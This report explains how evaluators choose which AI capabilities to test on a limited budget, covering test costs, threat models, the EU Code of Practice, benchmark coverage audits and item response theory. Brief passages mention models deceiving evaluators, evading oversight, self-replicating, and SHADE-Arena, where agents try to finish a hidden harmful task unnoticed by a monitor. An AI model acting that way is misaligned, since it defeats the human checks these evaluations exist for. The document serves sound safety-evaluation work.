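# Choosing which AI capabilities to test first, and how widely to test, on a limited budget

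## What evaluators have to decide and what testing costs

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, such as find a flaw in a piece of software or troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. Tests of what a model tends to do, such as whether it misleads its users, are a separate branch of evaluation. Developers of the most advanced models, called frontier models, run capability evaluations before release, as do government institutes and independent organisations. A developer that finds strong hacking or biology skills in a new model may make the model decline certain requests from the general public, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains.

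No evaluator can test a model for everything. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* makes this point about behaviour, arguing that nobody can put a model in every possible environment. The same is true of capability, because a general-purpose model accepts any request a person can type.

Limited time further restricts what evaluators can test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release but got four, NPR reported. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment. Independent evaluations often need 20 business days or more, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators. But outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation. More money would not have given SecureBio more days. Model Evaluation and Threat Research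 (METR), a nonprofit evaluator, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but even an evaluator with that much funding has to choose which tests to run before a release date.

### Kinds of test

In an early-2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, used "evaluation" to mean the complete process of measuring performance, including the test conditions, the grading and how evaluators report the result. A benchmark is one part of that process. It is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets evaluators compare models. Each question or task in a benchmark is an item, and one run of a model on one item is a trial. A pass is one trial on every item.

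The multiple-choice benchmark is the cheapest common format. The model reads a question and picks an answer, and a program marks it. Each trial takes one prompt and one short reply, so evaluators can cover many subjects quickly. However, the evidence is thin, because a model that answers virology questions correctly has the knowledge but may still be unable to guide a beginner through weeks of failed experiments.

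An agentic task comes closer to real work. The model acts over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The software that supplies these tools, along with memory and instructions, is called a scaffold. Success shows that the model can complete the whole task, at least in that setting. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) note in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that a single trial often uses hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure and charge for text.

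In expert probing, specialists question the model freely, follow up on half-right answers and try another approach when one fails, so they can notice things that a fixed list of test items would miss. Another team may struggle to repeat the result. The main expense is skilled people's time. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days to study a single hacking incident.

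An uplift study is a controlled trial that measures how much a model helps people by comparing participants who have access to it with participants who do not. It gives the most direct evidence about misuse, because the harm usually involves a person and a model together, but it is slow and expensive. In one recent cost comparison, METR valued skilled technical labour at $150 an hour. At that rate, forty participants working twenty hours each would cost $120,000, excluding the laboratory, graders and the model itself. Uplift studies are easier to run in software than in biology, since participants need only a computer, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) includes new data on how AI accelerates software developers.

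Tests that support stronger conclusions tend to cost more. Open Philanthropy asked for tests that could "rule in" a risk, meaning that a strong result would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. It expected such tests to require harder and more relevant tasks, adversarial testing and close work with specialists in the field, all of which cost more than a question set.

### Breadth and order

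Evaluators make two choices that are easy to confuse. Breadth is how many capabilities they test. Order covers both the sequence in which they test those capabilities and which ones they study most deeply.

Most plans combine screening tests with deep tests. A screening test is a cheap one that evaluators run on many capabilities to decide which deserve closer study. A deep test is an expensive examination of one capability through long agentic trials, expert probing or an uplift study. The terms describe a test's role in the plan, so the same agentic benchmark can be a screening test for a rich laboratory and a deep test for a university group.

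The order of testing matters even when the number of capabilities to test is fixed. Suppose two teams each plan to screen forty capabilities in ten days. One starts with the capabilities that could do the most damage, sees a worrying cyber result on the second day, and has eight days left to look into it. The other works alphabetically and gets the same result on the ninth day, too late for a deep test.

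The two choices also draw on the same budget. Open Philanthropy preferred tests of specific dangerous capabilities to tests of general precursors. It favored cyberattack tasks over general coding tasks, and tasks aimed at the hardest steps of an attack over both. A narrow test gives more information about the threat it targets but less about everything else, so a plan that uses only narrow tests needs many more of them to cover the same range of threats.

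### Why a missed capability usually costs more than a false alarm

A screening test can miss a capability the model has (a false negative) or indicate one it lacks (a false alarm). After a false alarm, evaluators run a deep test, find little, and lose some money and a few days. After a false negative, nobody checks for the capability again, and the developer may release the model without safeguards it would otherwise have added. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall them.

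As a rough rule, a deep test is worth running when *p* × *L* > *C*, where *p* is the probability that a capability is present despite a reassuring screening result, *L* is the loss if everyone misses it, and *C* is the cost of a deep test that would find it. If the test costs $10,000 and the loss would be $10 million, the test is worth running whenever *p* exceeds one in a thousand.

False alarms still do harm. On a fixed budget, each one uses up a deep test that another capability might have needed, so *C* includes whatever the evaluators had to drop. A false alarm that remains in the final assessment can also lead a developer to block legitimate work in medicine or computer security. For a capability that could do only minor harm, a false alarm may even be worse than a miss.

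### What a test costs

The best public cost figures are for agentic benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 trials across 9 models and 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The trials cost about $40,000 in total, which is less than $2 per trial, or roughly $490 per model-benchmark pair. Costs vary widely, however. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) uses cost data from Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard and reports that one pass through GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web search and reasoning, cost a median of $140 and a maximum of $2,829.

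Much of the expense of testing an agent comes from the length of its runs. An agent usually works in a loop, and at each step the scaffold sends the model the whole history so far. If every step adds *s* tokens, *n* steps require about *s* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens of input. Ten steps of 1,000 tokens require 55,000 tokens of input, while a hundred such steps require just over 5 million, about ninety times as many. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of construction-finance tasks, about 97% of all tokens were input for this reason. Providers' discounts for repeated text reduce the added cost.

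The model under test affects the cost as much. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a suite of 555 business-software tasks, lists $4.77 for a pass by GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model that scored 80.7%, and $191 for one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 82.7%. *EarthVerse* (2026), which tests scientific agents on natural hazards and other Earth-system problems, cost $3,272 to run with Claude Fable 5 and $43 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. A company choosing an agent can pick the cheaper model, but an evaluator assessing a new frontier model has to test that model, and so usually pays prices near the top of each range.

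The evaluator can change the scaffold, the number of items and the token limit. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a $22,000 comparison of agent configurations in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold. Spending more did not reliably improve the score. On GAIA, one agent using OpenAI's o3 model cost $2,828 and solved 28.5% of the items, while a different agent solved 57.6% for $1,686.

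Tests that imitate research cost even more. PaperBench asks an agent to replicate twenty machine-learning papers from scratch, and Hugging Face estimates that a full evaluation costs about $9,500. Roughly $8,000 of that is for running the agent's model, at the prices of OpenAI's older o1, and $1,320 is for another model to grade the work. Single long trials are at the top of the cost range. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model that human contributors had already optimised heavily, and allowed each to spend up to $10,000, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

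Newer software benchmarks fall between these extremes. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one run through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, costs several hundred dollars, and that a run of the multimodal version costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive model.

| Test | What the price covers | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRM-Agent-Bench | One pass, 555 tasks | $4.77 to $191 | *CRM-Agent-Bench* |
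| GAIA | One pass, 165 items | Median $140, maximum $2,829 | Ndzomga |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | One pass | Over $2,200 for the costliest model | *EarlyEval* |
| EarthVerse | One evaluation | $43 to $3,272 | *EarthVerse* |
| MLE-bench | One pass, 75 machine-learning contests | About $5,500 | Hugging Face |
| PaperBench | One pass, 20 papers | About $9,500 | Hugging Face |
| METR's training speed-up task | One long trial | Up to $10,000 | The Decoder |

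Most of these figures cover only computing and model charges, not the salaries of the people who build the tasks, repair the scaffold and read the transcripts. Testing can also take a lot of machine time. *Video2World* (2026), in which coding agents build interactive simulations from video, tested nine agents on 222 tasks. This cost about $9,700 in model charges and took 1,044 hours of agent time and 286 hours on graphics processors. Evaluators can run such trials in parallel; Kapoor and colleagues cut weeks of testing to hours by spreading the work over hundreds of virtual machines.

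Because testing is expensive, the leaderboard also has gaps. It had grown to 29,923 trials and 54 models by the time of *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), but only 9 models appeared on every benchmark, and many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark were missing.

### The price of repetition

Nearly all the benchmark prices above cover a single trial per item, but a model's performance varies between trials. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which an agent's score fell from 60% on a single trial to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight of eight trials. If the agent had had an independent 60% chance of success on every trial of every item, the second figure would have been below 2%. The agent was evidently reliable on some items and inconsistent on others, which a single trial per item cannot show. In *CFAgentBench*, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best single-trial score,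 0.67, but fell to 0.38 when the scoring took account of five trials per task.

Cost rises in proportion to the number of trials. With eight trials instead of one, the $40,000 leaderboard would cost about $320,000, and one agent's PaperBench evaluation would cost more than $75,000.

For dangerous capabilities, the useful number is often the chance of at least one success, because an attacker can discard failures and try again. If a model succeeds on a fraction *q* of trials, its chance of at least one success in *k* independent trials is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. For a model with a 20% success rate, that chance rises from 20% in one trial to 83% in eight.

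Some tests need fewer than eight trials per item. On a benchmark of 165 items, luck on individual items partly cancels out, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points even from one pass. With 20 items, the standard error is 11 points. Repetition is therefore most valuable for deep tests, which have few items but are also the most expensive to repeat.

### What $100,000 buys

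This example assumes that an evaluator has $100,000 to test one new model and screens for each capability with one agentic benchmark. The highest prices that Ndzomga lists for seven benchmarks average about $1,090 a pass, which is a reasonable guess for a frontier model. The median prices average about $113. The example assumes that deep testing costs $10,000 a trial, which is METR's ceiling.

| Plan | Capabilities screened once, at the highest prices | Capabilities screened once, at median prices | Deep trials |
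|---|---|---|---|
| All breadth | About 90 | About 890 | 0 |
| Half and half | About 45 | About 440 | 5 |
| All depth | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Eight trials per item would shrink the first plan from about 90 capabilities to 11 at the highest prices.

Now suppose that the evaluator's list has 90 capabilities and that the model has exactly one dangerous one, but nobody knows which. A screening test catches it 60% of the time and raises no false alarms, and each deep trial has a 20% chance of revealing it. The all-breadth plan flags the dangerous capability 60% of the time but leaves no money to confirm it. The half-and-half plan has a 50% chance of screening the dangerous capability, a 60% chance of flagging it if screened, and a 67% chance of confirming it in five trials if flagged, so it finds and confirms the capability about 20% of the time. The all-depth plan puts ten trials into one capability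 chosen at random and finds the dangerous one about 1% of the time.

Those odds reverse if the evaluator starts with good information. Someone who is 90% sure where the danger lies, and spends all ten trials there, confirms it about 80% of the time. A developer willing to add safeguards based on a flag alone has more reason to test widely, while one that requires confirmation has to reserve money for deep trials.

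## Choosing which capabilities go on the list

Evaluators can build a list of capabilities by starting from harms or from skills. If they start from harms, they describe a disaster, ask what prevents it today, and test whether the model removes that obstacle. If they start from skills, they take a classification of skills and sample every part of it, regardless of how each skill might be used. Each method tends to leave out capabilities that the other would include.

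### Working back from harm

The harm-based method starts with a threat model, which is an account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and which of those steps an AI model could help with. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among the large AI developers that belong to the Forum, describes the usual sequence. Developers first pick a broad domain, such as biological weapons. They then work with specialists to write attack scenarios, drawing on past cases and on what they expect models to be able to do. The specialists identify the bottlenecks, the barriers that currently stop people from carrying out the scenario, and evaluators build tests around those.

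For example, someone with little scientific training who planned an attack with a biological agent would have to choose an agent, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the product. If the specialists think that laboratory work stops most novices, because experiments fail in ways that written instructions do not cover, then the capability to test is coaching a novice through practical laboratory problems. For a cheap test, evaluators could give the model troubleshooting questions, some with images, and compare its answers with those of trained professionals. A more expensive test would be an uplift study in which novices carry out a harmless procedure.

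If novices using the model still perform well below expert level, evaluators can take that as evidence that the barrier remains. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this reading depends on the assumption that the danger becomes unacceptable only as people approach expert ability.

A team that lists only "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) has not yet decided what to test, because different scenarios need different tests. Helping someone build a weapon, for example, takes different skills from helping someone steal one.

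The reason to start from a harm is that the money then goes where the harm would be greatest. General benchmarks contain very little on the worst harms. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, classified 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks and found 17 that tested CBRN capabilities. An evaluator who drew 10,000 of those questions at random would expect to get fewer than one of the 17. A team that starts from the harm can write several hundred questions about it and already knows what a high score would mean.

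However, this works only if the specialists have found the right bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a team that treats thinking up new biological threats as the barrier. A model that fails this test could still help an attacker in ways the team didn't test. An attacker could also combine two models, one good at ideas and the other at practical details, even if each fails on its own. And a model that fails with today's tools may pass with next year's, so evaluators have to keep revising the threat model.

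### Working forward from ability

Researchers built early broad benchmarks to learn what language models could do in general. BIG-bench (2022) gathered more than 200 tasks from several hundred contributors, on subjects from linguistics and mathematics to social bias and software, so its coverage depended on what they chose to submit. Stanford University's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, 2022) first classified the kinds of task, subject matter and language that a model might face, then selected a subset to test and listed what it had left out.

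Prandi and colleagues found that four of the five leading developers they reviewed used BIG-Bench Hard, a smaller version of BIG-bench made up of 23 tasks on which the models of the time did badly. It contained 574 of the 851 questions on long-term planning that they found across the benchmarks in their study. But selecting tasks for difficulty left it with no questions on cyberattack, CBRN weapons or autonomous operation.

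A current successor, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), bases its classification on more than a century of psychological research into how human abilities group together. It adds five branches of knowledge and accounts separately for factors that make a question harder or easier without changing the ability it requires, such as how easily a model could guess the answer. *Scales++* (2025), which reuses the scheme, lists dimensions such as logical reasoning, spatial navigation and understanding other minds. An AI model, GPT-4o, reads each benchmark item and rates how much of each dimension it demands, from 0 to 5.

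*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies a similar method to ordinary work, with 18 capabilities and the same range of ratings. Most adults could meet a level 1 demand, and only a small minority could meet level 5. The researchers set these levels partly by intuition about how common each degree of ability is.

Ratings like these let an evaluator find gaps in the planned tests before running any model. Eighteen capabilities with five levels above zero make a grid of 90 cells. If no planned item demands more than level 2 of spatial reasoning, the evaluator can write harder ones. Ten items for every cell would take at most 900 items, and fewer in practice, since one item usually demands several capabilities. A screening test of that size costs little to run if the questions are short.

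The great advantage of this method over harm-based testing is that it does not depend on anyone having foreseen the harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested known risks, mostly with fixed prompts. Another 33 tested for new forms of risks that researchers already anticipated, and 5 covered problems that were known from other research but neglected in safety testing. Only 2 could reveal risks that nobody had foreseen, and one of those benchmarks used tests written by a language model.

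A skill classification has its own gaps. One based on human psychology omits any ability that people lack. The 2026 workplace list also leaves out, by design, the specialist skills that distinguish one worker from another, such as laboratory troubleshooting and writing attack code. High ratings in reasoning and natural science would suggest that a model might be good at these skills, but only a specific test could confirm it.

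Groups that choose capabilities based on harm also use general tests. The Frontier Model Forum recommends running broad knowledge benchmarks alongside specialised ones because the broad benchmarks can detect a jump in ability that the specialised ones miss.

### How a few domains came to dominate

Most developers' lists are short and similar. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they typically cover CBRN weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks and automated AI research, and some developers add deception and the ability to undermine human control. The Forum says this is because the assessments target severe harms, especially ones that affect national security. That criterion leaves out widespread harms that are individually small, however likely they are.

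Company policy then reinforced the choice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published safety frameworks that name in advance the capabilities that would call for safeguards, and the assessments check for those capabilities. Developers therefore have a reason to provide staff, tests and comparisons with earlier models for any domain with a capability threshold, the level at which they must act. Work on other domains has to be funded from whatever money is left.

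The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, has since made a similar selection. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign it must always consider four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the main addition to the Forum's list, and automated AI research comes under loss of control.

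The four named risks are a minimum. The full text, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), also requires signatories to list other risks the model could pose. They must consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must also take into account serious incidents and near misses, information about similar models, and outside evidence such as research literature, forecasts and interviews with experts.

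An appendix to the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives examples for this wider list, including major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, concentration of power, and harm to public mental health, privacy, economic security, democratic processes and the welfare of animals and other non-humans. The appendix also names 14 capabilities that could create risks. Some are plainly dangerous, such as evading human oversight, while others are general skills, such as learning new tasks, long-term planning, using tools and controlling physical systems. The Code therefore uses both methods, listing harms and capabilities separately.

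AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes this as an expansion of what companies did before. But considering a risk does not oblige a company to test for it. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The company applies those criteria itself, then writes scenarios and runs evaluations only for the risks that meet them. It could consider economic security, decide that its model poses no systemic risk there, and never test for it.

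The two lists also conflict over general skills. The Code treats computer use as a possible source of risk. The Frontier Model Forum argues that basic computer use may need no extra testing if it adds nothing to what an attacker can already do. It also argues that a new ability that helps with laboratory work may deserve thorough assessment even if the model's general scores are unremarkable. The Forum's rule saves money, but an evaluator can apply it only to attackers already in the threat model.

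### Ordering by urgency

Evaluators also have to decide what to test first. The Frontier Model Forum argues that the order should depend on when a capability could begin to do harm. Misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only once the model is widely available, so developers can test for it closer to release. Three kinds of capability can matter while the model is still inside the company:

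- Autonomous action, because a model might do something unexpected even in a controlled setting.
- Deception, because a model that can mislead its evaluators undermines the other test results.
- Abilities that would be especially valuable to a sophisticated adversary, who might steal the model's weights during training.

One domain can therefore appear at two points in the schedule. In biology, a model's ability to help a novice with basic laboratory work matters mainly after release, but its ability to help a well-equipped weapons programme with advanced design matters as soon as its weights are worth stealing. An evaluator who schedules "biology" as a single entry will test one of these abilities at the wrong time.

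The Forum also recommends earlier and more thorough testing for a model expected to improve greatly on its predecessor, because it may have entirely new abilities. A developer that can quickly modify or withdraw a model has more freedom to leave some questions until after release, but only where the possible harms would grow gradually rather than be sudden and severe.

A benchmark may reveal little about a half-trained model that has not yet had the further training that makes it useful, and the Forum acknowledges that testing during training needs more research. A low early score is therefore least reassuring for the capabilities that most need early tests, and evaluators should test these again on the finished model. But if evaluators wait until then to start testing, a window as short as SecureBio's leaves little time to investigate a surprising result.

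### A simple priority score

Within each stage of the schedule, evaluators still need to rank what remains. The Code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, and Zacherl's text allows anything from a verbal label to a range of percentages and euros. A score for choosing tests needs two more terms, closeness to the capability threshold and the cost of the test:

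priority = *S* × *H* × *T* / *C*

Here *S* is the loss if the harm happens, *H* is the chance that someone would cause it if the capability were available without safeguards, *T* is the chance that the model has reached the threshold, and *C* is the cost of the test. The result is the expected loss avoided per dollar of testing, assuming that the test would find the capability and that safeguards would then prevent the harm. This is the earlier rule for deep tests, with *T* in place of *p* and *S* × *H* in place of *L*.

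The figures below are invented to show how the score behaves.

| Capability | *S* | *H* | *T* | Expected loss | *C* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching novices in laboratory work | $10 billion | 0.1% | 20% | $2 million | $120,000 | 17 |
| Attacking software | $100 million | 10% | 50% | $5 million | $10,000 | 500 |
| Writing scam messages | $1 million | 50% | 90% | $450,000 | $1,000 | 450 |

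Dividing expected loss by the cost of testing favours capabilities that are cheap to test. Scam messages have the smallest expected loss but score almost as high as software attacks, while laboratory coaching scores by far the lowest because its test is an uplift study, which is expensive. It is safer to rank capabilities by expected loss first, then look for the cheapest test that could change a decision.

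The likelihood term is often close to a guess. If *H* for laboratory coaching were 1% instead of 0.1%, the expected loss would rise to $20 million and laboratory coaching would move from second place to first. Evaluators rarely have data that could show which value is right, so they should check whether the ranking stays the same when each estimate changes tenfold.

Counting how often people ask for something may seem a more objective way to estimate likelihood, and it works for common harms. Yu and colleagues combined one model's refusal rates with the frequency of different requests in real conversations. The refusal rates were similar, at about 98% for self-harm requests and 95% for hateful ones, but the estimated frequency of harmful answers was about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate. For a weapon that a single user could build, however, the same weighting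 would put the capability near the bottom of the list because almost nobody asks about it.

Multiplying 1-to-5 ratings for severity and likelihood can also rank rare catastrophes too low. Suppose each step up on either scale stands for a tenfold increase. A risk rated 5 for severity and 1 for likelihood then has the same expected loss as one rated 3 for both, but multiplying the ratings gives 5 for the first and 9 for the second. Adding the ratings avoids this, but only if every step on both scales stands for the same multiple. Few benchmark makers have worked out what their steps mean. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled justification.

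Judging how close a model is to a threshold is hardest, and matters most, when the model is near it. A small gain on a benchmark may then reflect real progress towards a dangerous ability, as the Frontier Model Forum warns, whereas far below the threshold even a large measurement error makes no difference. The score also treats each row as separate, although a test of autonomous action could inform judgements about both cyberattack and AI research. It cannot rank capabilities that are missing from the list.

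### What coverage audits have found

Coverage audits look for missing capabilities by sorting existing test questions under a list of risks or abilities. *Bench-2-CoP* is the largest that uses the Code's categories. Prandi and colleagues had human experts label 597 questions, chose the AI model that agreed with them best, and had it classify the rest. A question could count under several headings. The counts for capabilities were:

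| Capability | Questions, out of 194,955 |
|---|---|
| Processing images, sound and other media | 9,502 |
| Long-term planning | 851 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Controlling physical systems | 277 |
| Using tools or computers | 191 |
| Learning new tasks | 169 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Operating autonomously | 5 |
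| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

Even the largest count, 9,502 questions on images and other media, is misleading because most of those questions only describe something visual in words. Among the Code's four named risks, harmful manipulation accounted for 88.2% of all the questions, CBRN weapons for 1.7%, cyber offence for 0.8% and loss of control for 0.4%. The manipulation figure is so high because the researchers counted hallucination, a model's tendency to state falsehoods, as part of that risk. They treated tens of thousands of ordinary exam questions as tests for hallucination because a model might answer them wrongly.

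The choice of benchmarks explains some of the gaps. The researchers left out coding and mathematics benchmarks and SecureBio's tests, which OpenAI and Anthropic had both used. They worked with 13 capabilities, while the final Code has 14. They counted 115,700 questions for MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, but about 100,000 of those are training material and only about 14,000 are in the test itself. The percentages are therefore rough. The counts still show that an evaluator cannot rely on popular general benchmarks to cover dangerous capabilities, but they are not evidence that developers never test for them.

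Specialised tests exist for all three capabilities with a count of zero. The Frontier Model Forum cites METR's RE-Bench for AI research. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes RepliBench, which has 86 tasks on self-replication, and SHADE-Arena, in which agents try to complete a hidden harmful task without a monitor noticing.

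One audit sorts 40 safety benchmarks for AI agents under ten risks. Nine deal mainly with interactions between several agents, seven with attacks on an agent's memory, six with autonomy and control, and none with robustness. Many of the benchmarks measure how agents tend to behave rather than what they can do, so they can supply only part of a list of capabilities.

A risk can also have many benchmarks and still be tested only shallowly. All nine multi-agent benchmarks used artificial environments and gave the agents limited tools. When Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks covering three of the risks, they found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. Four benchmarks are too few to tell whether this reflects real differences between the risks or differences in test design. Either way, an evaluator should not assume that one safety benchmark can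 substitute for the others.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), the most direct successor to *Bench-2-CoP*, began with the Code's four risks and looked for tests that fit them. It linked benchmarks to specific harms and those harms to the four risks, then chose 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks. The items covered every category, but unevenly. Of 12,039 responses that two AI graders both scored, 6,605 concerned manipulation and only 550 concerned loss of control. The project's safety scores mostly reflect how models respond to harmful requests, so a good score does not mean that a model lacks the underlying capability.

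Readers can easily miss such limits. In a survey of 21 people who tried the project's public dashboard, 20 said they understood what a score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of 210 safety benchmarks specified which risks they did not cover. They recommend that every benchmark state these omissions and its assumptions about how people will use the model.

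## Predicting many results from a few cheap tests

Evaluators with a long list of capabilities can save money by testing some of them and predicting the rest. This works because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. For example, evaluators who know a model's scores in graduate-level science and programming can make a good guess at its score in competition mathematics.

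### Why scores rise and fall together

Benchmark results can be arranged in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of hidden quantities that could reproduce the scores in the table. If one number per model accounts for most of the differences in scores, they call it a general factor. Charles Spearman described such a factor in human test results in 1904.

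Language models show the same pattern. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found that one factor explained 85% of the variance (how much scores differ) among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models' results on 27 HELM tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tested 65 models on 163 tasks and found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance.

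*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) covers the largest set of recent frontier models and also summarises the two earlier studies. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score, so they hid some of the known scores and checked how many factors recovered them best. Predictions were most accurate with two factors and got worse with more.

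The main factor was general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rose with it. The other factor separated kinds of work, with coding and long documents at one end and web search and competition mathematics at the other. Two old models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ranked above GPT-5.5 on this second factor, so it did not track overall strength.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also report that two factors explained over 90% of the variance in every group of models tested on the same benchmarks. This is weaker evidence because the groups were small. The group with the most benchmarks had 13 but included only 6 models, and two factors would explain much of the variance in a table of that size even if the numbers were random.

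The strength of a general factor also depends on which models are in the table. If a table mixes tiny models with the largest ones, nearly every benchmark will rank them in the same order. Among a dozen frontier models of similar ability, the general factor accounts for less of the variation in scores, and differences in particular skills matter more.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, relies on the same regularity in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, Burnham (2025) reduced the scores behind the index to general capability plus a remaining pattern that differed between developers. An evaluator can use such a number to see that a new model is well ahead of its predecessors and deserves early testing. The number does not show which capabilities improved, and two models with the same value could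 differ widely in their ability to find software flaws.

### Item response theory

Item response theory is a statistical method that psychologists developed for human exams. It connects a general ability to the chance of answering a particular item correctly:

p(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *d*)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, *d* is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and *a* is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. With *a* = 1, a model one unit above the item's difficulty has a 73% chance, and a model two units above has an 88% chance. With *a* = 2, a model only one unit above has an 88% chance. If *a* is close to zero, strong and weak models do about equally well, so you learn almost nothing about ability from the answer.

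Evaluators estimate *d* and *a* for each item from the answers of many earlier models. They then hold those values fixed, give a new model a few items, and find the θ that best fits its answers. With that θ, the formula gives the model's chance of solving each remaining item in the collection. The average of those chances over a benchmark is the model's predicted score.

Some items improve the estimate of θ more than others. Suppose that a model's ability were slightly higher than the evaluator thinks. Its chance of a correct answer, *p*, would rise by *a* × *p*(1 − *p*) for each unit of ability, which is the slope of the curve. The answer itself is partly luck, with variance *p*(1 − *p*). Fisher information, the standard measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity, is the square of the slope divided by the variance:

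information = *a*²*p*²(1 − *p*)² / (*p*(1 − *p*)) = *a*²*p*(1 − *p*)

Since *p*(1 − *p*) equals 1/4 − (*p* − 1/2)², it is largest when *p* is one half. Among items with the same discrimination, the most informative is therefore one that the model has an even chance of solving. The evaluator learns little from an item that the model will almost certainly solve or almost certainly fail.

The information from each item adds to a total, and the standard error of the ability estimate is at best 1 divided by the square root of that total. With *a* = 1, an item with *p* = 0.5 provides 0.25 units of information, so sixteen such items provide 4 units and a standard error of at best 0.5. Halving that error takes four times as many items.

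### Information per token

A less informative item can be the better choice if it uses far fewer tokens. With *a* = 1, an item with *p* = 0.95 provides 0.0475 units of information, about a fifth as much as an item with *p* = 0.5. But suppose the item with *p* = 0.5 is a long problem that uses 6,000 tokens, while the easier one is a short question that uses 100. The short question then provides about 11 times as much information per token. To collect 4 units, an evaluator could run 16 of the long problems, using 96,000 tokens, or 85 of the short questions, using 8,500.

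The advantage depends on the short questions having high discrimination. If their discrimination were 0.3 instead of 1, each would provide only 0.0043 units of information, and the short questions and long problems would provide almost the same information per token. Below 0.3, the long problems would provide more.

Evaluators also face a circular problem, because they need to know a model's ability in order to pick items that it has an even chance of solving. Adaptive item selection gets around this by choosing one item at a time:

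1. Start with a guess at the model's ability, such as the average of earlier models.
2. Choose the item that would provide the most information, or the most information per token, at that ability.
3. Run the item and update the estimate.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out or a stopping rule applies.

A model that keeps answering correctly soon receives harder items. This can greatly reduce the number of items needed. For a model with ability θ = 2, an item with difficulty *d* = 2 provides 0.25 units of information, compared with 0.105 for an item with *d* = 0.

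### What sixteen items can predict

Krumdick and colleagues tested this approach on an unusually wide collection of tasks. They ran 65 models from 26 organisations on 109,564 items, covering 163 tasks from 27 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine, law, finance and programming. Every model answered every item, so the researchers could hide some of the results, predict them and check the predictions.

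In each of 20 rounds, the researchers used 55 randomly chosen models to estimate the properties of the items and treated the other 10 as new. The method tested each new model on items from some tasks and predicted its scores on others. The average error across 112 unseen tasks was below 7 percentage points after 16 items and below 6 after 128.

Some of that error comes from the scores the researchers treated as correct, which were based on 128 items per task. For a model that gets half of such items right, chance alone would put its measured score off by about 3.5 points on average, so no method could have reduced the error to zero.

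The researchers extended the basic formula to include a general ability that affects every item and further abilities that matter more for some items than for others. They also chose the items whose answers would most reduce uncertainty about the scores they wanted to predict. This version did better than ordinary item response theory, especially as the number of items grew.

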